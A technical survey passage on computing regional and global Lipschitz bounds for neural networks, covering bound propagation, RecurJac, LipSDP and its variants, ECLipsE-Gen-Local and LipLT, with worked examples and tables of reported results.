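On a convex region, the regional constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian, which bound propagation bounds in two stages. It first computes a range for every neuron's pre-activation over the region, then bounds the norm of every Jacobian consistent with those ranges.

### Pre-activation ranges

Interval bound propagation passes a box through the network. Suppose each input j of a layer lies within d_j of a central value c_j. The layer's pre-activations then lie within |W|d of Wc + b, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the box for the next layer.

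Intervals discard the relation between neurons that depend on the same input. On the ramp network at base point 3 with radius 2.5, the hidden values lie in [1.5, 6.5] and [0, 4.5]. The output is the first minus the second, so its computed interval is [−3, 6.5], although the output stays between 1.5 and 2.

Linear bound propagation keeps much of this relation by bounding each neuron with linear functions. If the pre-activation y of an unstable neuron ranges from l to u, then

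λy ≤ relu(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line passes through the kink. To find an upper bound for a neuron deep in the network, the method writes its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's input x remains. If every coordinate of x stays within ε of x0, the resulting expression a·x + c is at most a·x0 + c + ε‖a‖₁.

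In the ramp example, the pre-activation x − 1 ranges from −0.5 to 4.5, so the neuron is unstable. Its upper line is 0.9(x − 0.5), and λ = 1 gives the lower line x − 1. Subtracting these from x + 1 shows that the output lies between 0.1x + 1.45 and 2. The lower bound is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1.5, so the computed range is exactly [1.5, 2].

Tighter pre-activation ranges give tighter Lipschitz bounds because they leave fewer neurons unstable. Suppose another layer computed relu(f(x) − 1) from the ramp network's output f(x). Its true pre-activation range is [0.5, 1], so the neuron is always on. Interval propagation would give [−4, 5.5], and the second stage would have to allow for the neuron switching off.

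### From ranges to Jacobians

The Jacobian is the product of weight matrices and slopes from the chord-slope identity, with tangent slopes in place of chord slopes. Only the tangent slopes depend on x. A ReLU neuron whose range lies on one side of zero has a fixed slope of 1 or 0. For an unstable neuron, the second stage allows any slope in [0, 1], which also covers the generalised Jacobian at the kink. For tanh and the sigmoid, the slope is largest at the point of the range nearest zero and smallest at the point farthest from it.

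As with chord slopes, treating the tangent slopes as independent can make the bound loose. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Over a region around zero, both neurons are unstable, and the derivative is the sum of their slopes. The slope ranges allow both slopes to be 1, which gives a bound of 2, but exactly one neuron is on at any nonzero input, so the sum there is always 1.

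### Deleting neurons that stay constant

The cheapest way to use the ranges is to remove the neurons that cannot switch on and multiply the norms of what is left. In 2021, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, proposed the bound

‖W_K V_(K−1)‖ · ‖V_(K−1) W_(K−1) V_(K−2)‖ · … · ‖V_1 W_1‖.

The diagonal matrix V_k has a 0 for every neuron in layer k that stays off throughout the region and a 1 for every other neuron. Each 0 deletes a row of one weight matrix and a column of the next. Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's 2-norm, so the resulting bound is at most the norm-product bound.

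This is nearly Avant and Morgansen's algorithm with every nonzero ratio r_i set to 1, which is the largest chord slope between two free inputs.

On the ramp network at base point −2 with radius 1.5, the neuron with pre-activation x − 1 stays off. Deleting it leaves a weight of 1 in each layer, so the product of the weights is 1, which is the exact regional constant. At base point 3 with radius 2.5, neither neuron stays off, so the result is still the norm-product bound of 2.

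Huang and colleagues designed the bound for use in training, so that the network adapts to it and more neurons become constant near each training image. An ordinary ReLU is constant only below zero, so they clip it at an upper threshold θ, learned separately for each neuron. A clipped neuron is also constant if its whole range lies above θ, and the method can then delete it too. They apply the same idea to MaxMin, an activation that outputs the larger and the smaller of two values, by capping the larger output and setting a floor under the smaller one.

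A penalty in the training loss encourages such neurons. For a clipped ReLU with range [l, u], the penalty is max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l). If the neuron can still vary, this equals θ plus the width of the range, u − l, so reducing the penalty narrows the range.

The main part of the loss uses the bound, L, to construct a worst case for each image. If the image can change by a length of up to ε, training adds √2εL to the score of every wrong class and leaves the correct class's score unchanged. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector. The network then learns to classify correctly even with these raised scores.

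On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues could guarantee the correct class under every change of length up to 36/255 for 54.3% of test images with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin. Both these figures and the accuracy on unchanged images were higher than for the earlier Lipschitz-based training methods in their comparison. They could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. However, they trained these networks to suit the bound, so we can't infer how much deletion would tighten a bound on an ordinary network.

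### Bounding the entries of the Jacobian

Multiplying norms loses the cancellation between the two neurons at base point 3. Bounds on the individual entries of the Jacobian preserve it, because they keep the signs of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of output j with respect to input k is a sum over the hidden neurons r:

Σ_r W2_jr · s_r · W1_rk,

where s_r is the slope of neuron r. To find the largest possible value, take the upper end of the slope interval wherever the product of the two weights is positive and the lower end wherever it is negative. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value.

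At base point 3 with radius 2.5, the first slope is 1, the second lies in [0, 1], and the products of weights are 1 and −1. The derivative therefore lies in [0, 1], which gives a bound of 1. At base point −2 with radius 1.5, the first slope lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so the derivative again lies in [0, 1] and the bound is again 1. Both bounds equal the regional constant.

In a deeper network, one can carry such intervals backward from the output, one layer at a time. But each step treats the entries of the incoming gradient as unrelated, even when they all depend on the same slope. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, found a way to recover part of this relation. RecurJac goes through the layers from the output to the input and examines the gradient that reaches each neuron:

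1. If the gradient's interval has a fixed sign, the sign of the neuron's next weight determines which end of the slope interval gives the extreme value. The algorithm fixes the slope at that end. A fixed slope is just a number, so the weight matrices on either side of the neuron merge into one, and the problem becomes that of a network with one layer fewer. The algorithm then calls itself on this shallower network.
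2. If the gradient can have either sign, the algorithm uses the extreme values of the gradient's interval and goes no further for that neuron.

The function relu(relu(x1 + x2 + 10) + relu(x1 − x2 + 10) − 20) shows how RecurJac can improve on plain intervals. When both inputs stay within 1 of zero, the inner neurons are always on and the function equals relu(2x1), so x2 has no effect. The outer neuron is unstable, so the gradient reaching each inner neuron lies in [0, 1]. Plain intervals bound the derivative with respect to x2 by [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Because both gradients are nonnegative, RecurJac can merge the weight matrices, and the weights of x2 cancel to give 0. This lowers the ∞-norm bound on the Lipschitz constant from 3 to 2, which is exact.

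Zhang and colleagues prove that the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values is again a Lipschitz bound, in every p-norm with p from 1 to infinity. For the ∞-norm, they tighten this bound by summing the entries of known sign before bounding them, so that slopes shared by several entries can cancel. The method applies to any activation whose slope lies between zero and a fixed positive number. It also covers max pooling, since the maximum of two values equals relu(h1 − h2) + relu(h2) − relu(−h2), and a few such layers handle larger windows.

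Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that links the two kinds of local constant. On the way from x0 to an input at distance R, a path passes through balls of every radius t from 0 to R, so the output changes by at most the integral of the regional constants L(B_t) over those radii. Regional constants never fall as t grows, so dividing by R gives

L(x0, B_R) ≤ (1/R) ∫ L(B_t) dt, for t from 0 to R,

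where B_t is the ball of radius t around x0. On the ramp network at base point −2, the regional constant is 0 up to radius 1 and 1 beyond it. For R = 1.5 the integral is 0.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 1/3, the exact base-point constant. At base point 3 with R = 2.5, the regional constant is 0 up to radius 2, and the result is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, which is also exact.

In their tests, Zhang and colleagues used 30 radii to approximate the integral from above. For a four-layer MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, they could rule out a switch to the second most likely class for changes of up to 0.0735 per pixel, on average over 100 images. The average was 0.0423 with Fast-Lip, an earlier method that bounds the Jacobian without recursion.

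### Linear bounds through the backward pass

RecurJac loses the relation between neurons whenever a gradient can have either sign. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps some of this relation by also using linear bounds in the second stage. It treats the calculation of the Jacobian's norm as an extension of the network. The original network computes the pre-activations, and a backward graph attached to it multiplies gradients by slopes and weights. Linear bounds can then pass through the backward graph as through an ordinary network.

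The weights are constants, so the step that needs a new relaxation is the product of an unstable neuron's slope s, anywhere in [0, 1], and the incoming gradient g. For a given g, the product sg can be anything between 0 and g. Its exact upper limit is therefore relu(g), and its exact lower limit is −relu(−g). If g lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U, straight lines across these two curves give

L(U − g)/(U − L) ≤ sg ≤ U(g − L)/(U − L).

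Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of bounding lines is tighter at any value of g strictly between L and U. If L is zero or more, the lower and upper limits simplify to 0 and g, and if U is zero or less, they simplify to g and 0. When the sign of g is unknown, RecurJac uses the constants L and U instead of the lines, which gives a box with twice the area of the region between the lines.

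The linear bounds enclose a smaller area than the constant bounds, but it matters more that they still depend on g. Suppose two unstable neurons receive the same gradient g in [−1, 1], and their weights from one input are 1 and −1. The derivative with respect to that input is s_a g − s_b g. With constant bounds, each product lies in [−1, 1], so the difference lies in [−2, 2]. With linear bounds, the upper limit of the first product is (g + 1)/2 and the lower limit of the second is (g − 1)/2. Subtracting cancels g and leaves an upper limit of 1. By symmetry the lower limit is −1, and both limits are the true extremes.

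The ∞-norm of the Jacobian is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Shi and colleagues bound each absolute value from above by the line joining its values at the two ends of the entry's interval, then pass the sum back through the graph. For the ramp network, this again gives 1 at both base points. For other activations, they use the same construction with the interval of possible slopes in place of [0, 1].

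If time allows, branching tightens the result. The algorithm chooses an unstable neuron and splits the problem into a case with slope 0 and a case with slope 1. It bounds each case, and the larger bound holds for the whole region. To choose a neuron, it multiplies the area between the two lines, (U − L)²/2, by the coefficient of the neuron's term in the bound. It keeps splitting the cases with the largest bounds until time runs out or no unstable neurons remain.

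Splitting one neuron leaves the ranges of the others unchanged, so impossible combinations of on and off neurons can remain. For relu(x) − relu(−x), one of the four final cases has both neurons on, so the bound is still 2.

### Comparison with exact and older methods

Shi and colleagues first tested small networks on synthetic data with 16 inputs and 10 classes, where an exact solver could sometimes find the true constant. They limited the solver to 1,000 seconds and their own branching to 60. For a network of depth 4 with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, the exact constant was 12.32. RecurJac gave 13.95, and the linear bounds gave 13.24, which branching reduced to 12.36. The exact solver took 382 seconds, the linear bounds took 9, and the version with branching took 16.

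At depth 8, the exact solver ran out of time with an upper bound of 18,938. RecurJac gave 195, and the linear bounds gave 35.6 without branching and 30.3 with it. At depth 2, however, RecurJac was tighter than the linear bounds without branching, giving 15.45 against their 16.00, where the exact value was 15.42. The optimality proof covers only the lines for a single product and does not guarantee the best final bound for a network.

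The table gives Lipschitz constants in the ∞-norm, computed without branching. For each image dataset, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 test examples. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time for Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
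| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

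The original RecurJac program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues implemented its relaxation in their own code for those networks. Branching for about a minute lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397, but it lowered the bound for the convolutional MNIST network by only 0.3%. Splitting a few neurons makes little difference when very many are unstable.

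These bounds are much lower than those from older methods, but on deeper networks they may still be too high to be useful. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound of 1.05 million allows a change of 1/255 in every pixel to move an output by up to about 4,100. The two extra convolutional layers raised the bound 56-fold, compared with 158-fold for RecurJac and 214-fold for the product of norms. Without exact values or lower bounds for these networks, we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from larger Lipschitz constants and how much from looser bounds. Shi and colleagues say their method still cannot handle networks with tens of convolutional layers.

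Bounds on the Jacobian's entries can also determine an entry's sign, which shows whether an output rises or falls with an input. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census data whether a person has a high income, then varied one feature at a time over its full range while holding the others fixed. They proved that the predicted confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, and with age for 40. RecurJac proved this for 95 and 32 people, respectively.

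### Why the bounds loosen as the region grows

A larger region widens the pre-activation ranges, so more neurons become unstable and more slopes become uncertain. The widening compounds with depth because each layer multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by |W|. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3, four layers can widen the ranges by a factor of 81. In the backward pass, uncertain slopes produce wider gradient intervals, and more of those intervals include both signs. RecurJac then merges fewer matrices, and the lines of the linear relaxation move farther apart.

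At very small radii these effects disappear, and entry bounds and linear bounds both reduce to the norm of the Jacobian at the base point. The deletion bound, like Avant and Morgansen's, can still be too large because both multiply norms.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of radius on a three-layer network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, again with 16 inputs:

| Radius | Exact constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
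|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

The unknown constant at radius 0.2 is at least 15.71, because a regional constant never falls as the region grows, and at most 27.27, the value that a semidefinite program gave at every radius. RecurJac's bound is therefore between 2.4 and 4.2 times the true constant, and the branched bound is between 1.2 and 2.1 times it. Most of the growth in the bounds between radius 0.1 and radius 0.2 comes from the methods becoming looser, not from growth in the true constant.

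The product of layer norms in the same experiment was 33.02, below both unbranched bounds at radius 0.2. A product taken entirely in the ∞-norm could not be lower than these bounds, because propagated intervals never exceed the entries of |W_K| … |W_1|, and the ∞-norm of that matrix is at most the product of the layers' ∞-norms. The 33.02 was probably computed in a different norm and converted afterward. It is worth also computing the global bounds that take little compute and keeping the smallest sound result.

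Zhang and colleagues ran similar sweeps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 5 to 10 layers, using one random image from each dataset. At small radii, RecurJac's bounds were sometimes several orders of magnitude below those of Fast-Lip. As the radius grew, the bounds levelled off at the value for the worst combination of slopes, which is a valid upper bound on the global constant. Even this was orders of magnitude below the norm-product bound.

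### Norms and cost

Huang and colleagues use the 2-norm, and RecurJac supports every p-norm. Shi and colleagues use only the ∞-norm. They warn that their approach may be much looser in the 2-norm, because linear bound propagation bounds each neuron separately. For a network with m outputs, any ∞-norm bound L implies a 2-norm bound of √m · L, but the √m factor can remove the advantage.

Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of the computation in forward passes. Computing the interval ranges takes about two passes, one with W and one with |W|. Each step of power iteration for the deletion bound takes about two more, so ten steps bring the total to roughly 22. The deleted rows and columns differ between inputs, so Huang and colleagues have to repeat the power iteration for every image.

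Linear ranges take more computation because each hidden neuron needs its own backward substitution. For a fully connected network whose N hidden neurons form layers of similar width, this is equivalent to about N forward passes. The Jacobian stage of RecurJac or the method of Shi and colleagues adds about N more for each output. With 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the total is on the order of 11,000 passes, though a graphics card can run many of them at once. Branching repeats much of this computation for every new case.

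| Method | Norm | Approximate cost in forward passes | Bound at −2, radius 1.5 (true value 1) | Bound at 3, radius 2.5 (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Huang and colleagues) | 2-norm | 2, plus 2 per step of power iteration | 1 | 2 |
| RecurJac | any p-norm | N, plus about N per output | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds (Shi and colleagues) | ∞-norm | N, plus about N per output, times the number of cases when branching | 1 | 1 |

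RecurJac can also run forward, from the input to the output, which usually gives slightly tighter bounds. This is much slower on images because it must repeat the recursion for every input coordinate instead of every output, and images have far more pixels than classes. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues computed one bound with backward RecurJac in 10.5 seconds on a single processor core. Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds, and the two forward versions of RecurJac took one hour and five hours.

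## Bounds over a region from semidefinite programs and their closed-form relaxations

Semidefinite programs bound the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, where linear bound propagation can be loose, with all the neurons handled together. They take more computation than linear bound propagation, so later methods split the program into smaller ones or replace it with a formula.

### LipSDP for one hidden layer

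A symmetric matrix M is negative semidefinite if zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z, and positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of some variables, subject to the constraint that a matrix whose entries are linear in those variables is semidefinite. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a program, LipSDP, for the global constant. Consider a network W_2 φ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 and two free inputs. Let d be the difference between the inputs, v = W_1 d the difference between their pre-activations, and w the difference between their hidden outputs. If every chord of the activation φ has a slope between α and β, each neuron satisfies

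(w_i − αv_i)(βv_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

This is the sector condition that Yin and colleagues use around an equilibrium, except that both endpoints of the chord can vary. For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1.

The goal is the smallest ρ for which ‖W_2 w‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖². Suppose that some multipliers t_i ≥ 0 satisfy

‖W_2 w‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2 Σ t_i (w_i − αv_i)(βv_i − w_i) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and w, including those that the network cannot produce. For differences that the network can produce, the sum is at least zero. The first two terms together are then at most zero, so √ρ is a sound bound on the global constant.

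The left side is a quadratic form in d and w. The condition therefore says that a symmetric matrix with these blocks is negative semidefinite, where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers:

- top left: −2αβ W_1ᵀTW_1 − ρI
- top right: (α + β) W_1ᵀT, with its transpose at bottom left
- bottom right: W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T

Both ρ and T enter linearly, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program. For a deeper network, the program adds the constraints of all hidden layers, and its matrix has one block row per layer.

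Fazlyab and colleagues offer three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier, LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, and LipSDP-Network adds multipliers that couple pairs of neurons.

### The ramp network by hand

In the ramp network both pre-activations change by d, and the output changes by e = w_1 − w_2. With T = tI, the condition is

e² − ρd² + 2t[w_1(d − w_1) + w_2(d − w_2)] ≤ 0.

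Let p = w_1 + w_2, so that w_1² + w_2² = (p² + e²)/2. The left side becomes

(1 − t)e² − t(p − d)² + (t − ρ)d².

The values of d, e and p are free, so this is never positive only if t ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is 1, which gives a bound of 1, the exact global constant. The norm-product bound is 2.

LipSDP avoids the looseness that misalignment causes in the norm product. The ReLU constraints, added with equal weights, confine w to a ball centred at v/2 with radius ‖v‖/2. The only point in that ball with norm ‖v‖ is w = v, which has no effect on the output.

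LipSDP still treats the slopes of different neurons as independent. Its bound is at least ‖W_2 S W_1‖ for every diagonal matrix S with entries between α and β, because w = Sv satisfies every constraint. For relu(x) − relu(−x), LipSDP therefore gives 2, as the interval methods do, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP's bounds on MNIST networks nearly matched the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU networks, this norm can exceed the true constant, as in the example just given, where the product is 2 and the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound on LipSDP's own result, since the slopes in S can all be 1. The match therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the best value possible with independent slopes, which can still exceed the true constant. In the same experiments,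 LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods.

### Why the network variant is unsound

LipSDP-Network assumes that two neurons with the same activation also obey the slope condition jointly. For a pair of neurons, it replaces w_i with w_1 − w_2 and v_i with v_1 − v_2 in that condition. This implies that if two pre-activations change by the same amount, the two outputs do too.

The ramp network violates this. When x moves from −0.5 to 0.5, both pre-activations rise by 1, but one hidden output rises by 1 and the other stays at 0. The slope condition holds between any two points on one activation curve, but here the neurons start from different pre-activations, so their changes follow different parts of the curve. The proof by Fazlyab and colleagues establishes the joint condition for a single function with value 0 at 0, then applies it to shifted copies of the activation, which differ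 from neuron to neuron.

The error can make the bound arbitrarily small. Give each neuron the multiplier ε and the pair the multiplier 1/2. Because v_1 − v_2 = 0, the pair's term contributes −e², which cancels the e² from the output. What remains is

−εe² − ε(p − d)² + (ε − ρ)d²,

which is never positive if ρ = ε. With ε = 0.01, the program would "certify" a bound of 0.1 for a network whose constant is 1.

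LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are safe, because they constrain each neuron only by its own slope. Published figures from LipSDP-Network are not guarantees.

### From the whole space to a region

LipSDP uses the same slope interval for every neuron and every input. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, replace it with the range of slopes each neuron can have over a region. They compute pre-activation ranges by linear bound propagation, so only unstable ReLU neurons keep the interval [0, 1]. The resulting program has the same form as LipSDP, but its slope bounds α and β depend on the neuron, and it bounds the Lipschitz constant over the region.

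When α = β, the neuron satisfies w_i = αv_i. Its constraint holds with equality, so Hashemi and colleagues let its multiplier take either sign. One can also substitute αv_i for w_i and remove the neuron from the program.

Within radius 2.5 of x = 3, the first hidden neuron of the ramp network stays on, so w_1 = d and the output changes by d − w_2. The second neuron's slope lies in [0, 1], so the program gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant over the region. With radius 1, both neurons stay on, so their changes cancel and the bound is 0.

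Hashemi and colleagues also allow one of the two inputs to be fixed at a base point. The program then needs only chord slopes and bounds the base-point constant. They use this setting to study stability around an equilibrium, but they write out the slope intervals only for the case where both inputs range over the same set. With chord slopes in [0.8, 1] for the second neuron, the program around x = 3 gives a bound of 0.2.

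A shared multiplier can make the bound worse even when the slope intervals are narrower. If the program keeps both neurons and uses one multiplier for the layer, its bound is 1 on the whole line, but with the slopes for the region around 3 its best bound is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. Enforcing w_1 = d for the neuron with a fixed slope would require a very large multiplier, while the unstable neuron needs a moderate one. Removing neurons with fixed slopes before solving the program restores the bound of 1.

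### One small program per layer

The constraint on each layer involves only the changes in that layer's input and output, so the matrix for the whole network has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. Eliminating the layers one by one, starting at the input, replaces the large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones.

Xu and Sivaranjani used this structure in 2024 for ECLipsE, a method for global constants. Xu and Sivaranjani later extended it to regions as ECLipsE-Gen-Local. The region is a ball with centre x_c and radius r. Between layers, the algorithm passes a positive definite matrix M_i, which they call the messenger matrix. It has a simple meaning: if two inputs in the ball differ by d and the outputs of layer i differ by z, then

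zᵀM_i z ≤ ‖d‖².

In other words, M_i describes an ellipsoid that contains every change that an input change of length 1 can produce. At the input, M_0 is the identity, and the ellipsoid is the unit ball. For each hidden layer i, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. For each neuron, with weights a (a row of W_i), compute √(a M_(i−1)⁻¹ aᵀ). This bounds the change in its pre-activation per unit change in the input.
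2. Multiply this bound by r, and add and subtract the result from the neuron's pre-activation at x_c to get its range.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes over the range, and put them on the diagonals of matrices A_i and B_i.
4. Choose a diagonal matrix Λ_i of multipliers.
5. Compute the next messenger matrix from X = M_(i−1) + W_iᵀA_iΛ_iB_iW_i and M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i(A_i + B_i)W_i X⁻¹ W_iᵀ(A_i + B_i)Λ_i.

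The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_(K−1)⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, where K is the number of layers.

The slopes in step 3 depend on the bounds for the earlier layers, so the algorithm needs no separate pass to find the ranges. Step 2 compares each input only with the centre, so a base-point bound on each pre-activation would suffice there. The algorithm uses regional bounds instead, which are sound but can give wider ranges.

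For step 4, the most accurate variant, Acc, gives each neuron its own multiplier. It solves a small semidefinite program for the largest c such that M_i − cW_(i+1)ᵀW_(i+1) is positive semidefinite. This keeps the ellipsoid small in the directions the next layer responds to most. The Fast variant does the same with one multiplier for the whole layer.

For given multipliers, the small conditions together are equivalent to the large one. The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. A choice that is best for the next layer may be poor for the output, and the algorithm never revises it.

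A rounding error in a solver could also make a bound unsound. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check that the matrix condition holds for the multipliers the solver returns. If it fails, they use a simpler variant for that layer. When every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, they skip the program and merge the weight matrices on either side.

### The closed-form variant

The third variant, CF, needs no solver. If every slope interval starts at 0, then X equals M_(i−1), and a single multiplier for the layer has the closed form

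λ_i = 2 / σ_max(B_iW_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀB_i),

where σ_max is the largest singular value. If an interval starts above 0, CF lowers that end to 0, which keeps the bound sound but discards information. With B_i equal to the identity, this is the multiplier of ECLipsE-Fast, the closed-form method for global constants.

On the ramp network, ECLipsE-Fast gives λ = 2/2 = 1. The messenger matrix has the value 1 along (1, −1), and the output weights have squared length 2, so the bound is √2, or about 1.41. This lies between the true constant of 1 and the norm-product bound of 2. The bound is loose because the formula for λ does not use the output weights.

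Any multipliers that keep the messenger matrices positive definite give a sound bound. In the ramp network, every λ between 0 and 2 meets this condition and gives the bound √(2/λ), so choosing λ = 1.5 instead of 1 lowers the bound to 1.15. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a family of closed-form choices of multipliers that includes ECLipsE-Fast as a special case, and combine several of them to get tighter global bounds without a solver.

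### Results on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani generated 20 ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. They scaled each weight matrix to a random norm between 0.8 and 2.5, and used a ball of radius 1. The table gives the bounds for two of these networks and the run times on a laptop with a 12-core processor.

| Method | Scope | 15 layers of 40 neurons | Time | 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time |
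|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | global | 1,209 | not given | 106,596 | not given |
| LipSDP-Neuron | global | 3.91 | 21 s | 7.95 | 417 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | global | 10.1 | 14 s | 30.6 | 186 s |
| ECLipsE | global | 9.17 | 17 s | 34.2 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | global | 33.5 | 0.02 s | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | regional | 6.21 | 25 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Fast | regional | 10.8 | 13 s | 26.9 | 34 s |
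| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | regional | 31.8 | 0.2 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

For the larger network, Acc's bound was about 4,000 times smaller than LipSDP-Neuron's. For the smaller one, its regional bound was higher than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound, although the true regional constant cannot exceed the global one. Acc was tighter than LipSDP-Neuron for 9 of the 20 networks and looser for the other 11. The gains were very large when the network was nearly flat over the ball. Otherwise, choosing multipliers layer by layer loosened the bound more than the narrower slopes tightened it.

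Xu and Sivaranjani do not compare their method with the program of Hashemi and colleagues, which combines regional slopes with a joint choice of multipliers. Their results therefore do not separate the looseness caused by choosing multipliers layer by layer from the effect of the region.

### Shrinking the region

In another experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius from 5 down to 1/3125. They used networks of 5, 30 and 60 layers, with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have slope 0.01 below zero and 1 above it. For the 5-layer network, the norm-product bound was 67 and the norm of the Jacobian at the centre was 0.235.

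| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At the two smallest radii, Acc and Fast match the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, so they equal the true constant to the precision shown. CF stays about 44 times higher. It treats a neuron with a known slope of 1 as if its slope could be anything from 0 to 1, unless every slope in the layer is fixed and the algorithm merges the layer.

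In the deeper networks, Acc's bound drops suddenly as the radius shrinks. With 60 layers, it was 9.3 × 10¹¹ at radius 1/5 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at radius 1/25. At radius 1/625, it reached 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. Such a drop can happen because tight bounds on the early layers give narrow ranges, which fix more slopes and keep the bounds on later layers tight. At a larger radius, loose bounds on the early layers widen the ranges, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

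For a ball whose radius is just above the drop, the Jacobian's norm at the centre is a very weak check on the bound. The true constant could lie anywhere between the two, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from the network itself.

With 30 layers, Acc's bound rose from 0.00211 to 0.00221 when the radius fell from 1/125 to 1/625. The true constant cannot rise when the ball shrinks, so 0.00211 is also a valid bound for the smaller ball. When bounds are computed at several radii, the tightest valid bound at each radius is the lowest one found at that radius or any larger one.

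### LipLT: centring the slopes

LipLT reaches a closed form by another route. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues introduced it for global constants in 2023, in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. It splits each slope into the midpoint of its interval and a deviation from the midpoint. For a ReLU with slopes in [0, 1], the midpoint is 1/2 and the deviation is at most 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives

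L ≤ ½‖W_2W_1‖ + ½‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖.

The first term is the norm of the network with every slope at its midpoint. The second term bounds how much deviations from those midpoints can add.

On the ramp network, W_2W_1 = 0 because the two neurons cancel when their slopes are equal. The second term is ½ · √2 · √2 = 1, so LipLT gives the exact global constant.

In a deeper network, LipLT bounds the pre-activations of each layer in turn. Let m_k be the bound for layer k, with m_1 = ‖W_1‖. For ReLU with global slopes,

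m_k = 2^(−(k−1)) ‖W_k … W_1‖ + Σ 2^(−(k−j)) ‖W_k … W_(j+1)‖ m_j, for j from 1 to k − 1.

Each term in the sum carries the deviation at layer j through the later layers, with their slopes set to the midpoint. The result for the last layer bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound never exceeds the norm-product bound, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms and the coefficients add up to 1.

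For a region, each neuron has its own interval. Let C be the diagonal matrix of midpoints and H the diagonal matrix of half-widths. For one hidden layer, the same argument gives

‖W_2CW_1‖ + ‖W_2H^½‖ ‖H^½W_1‖.

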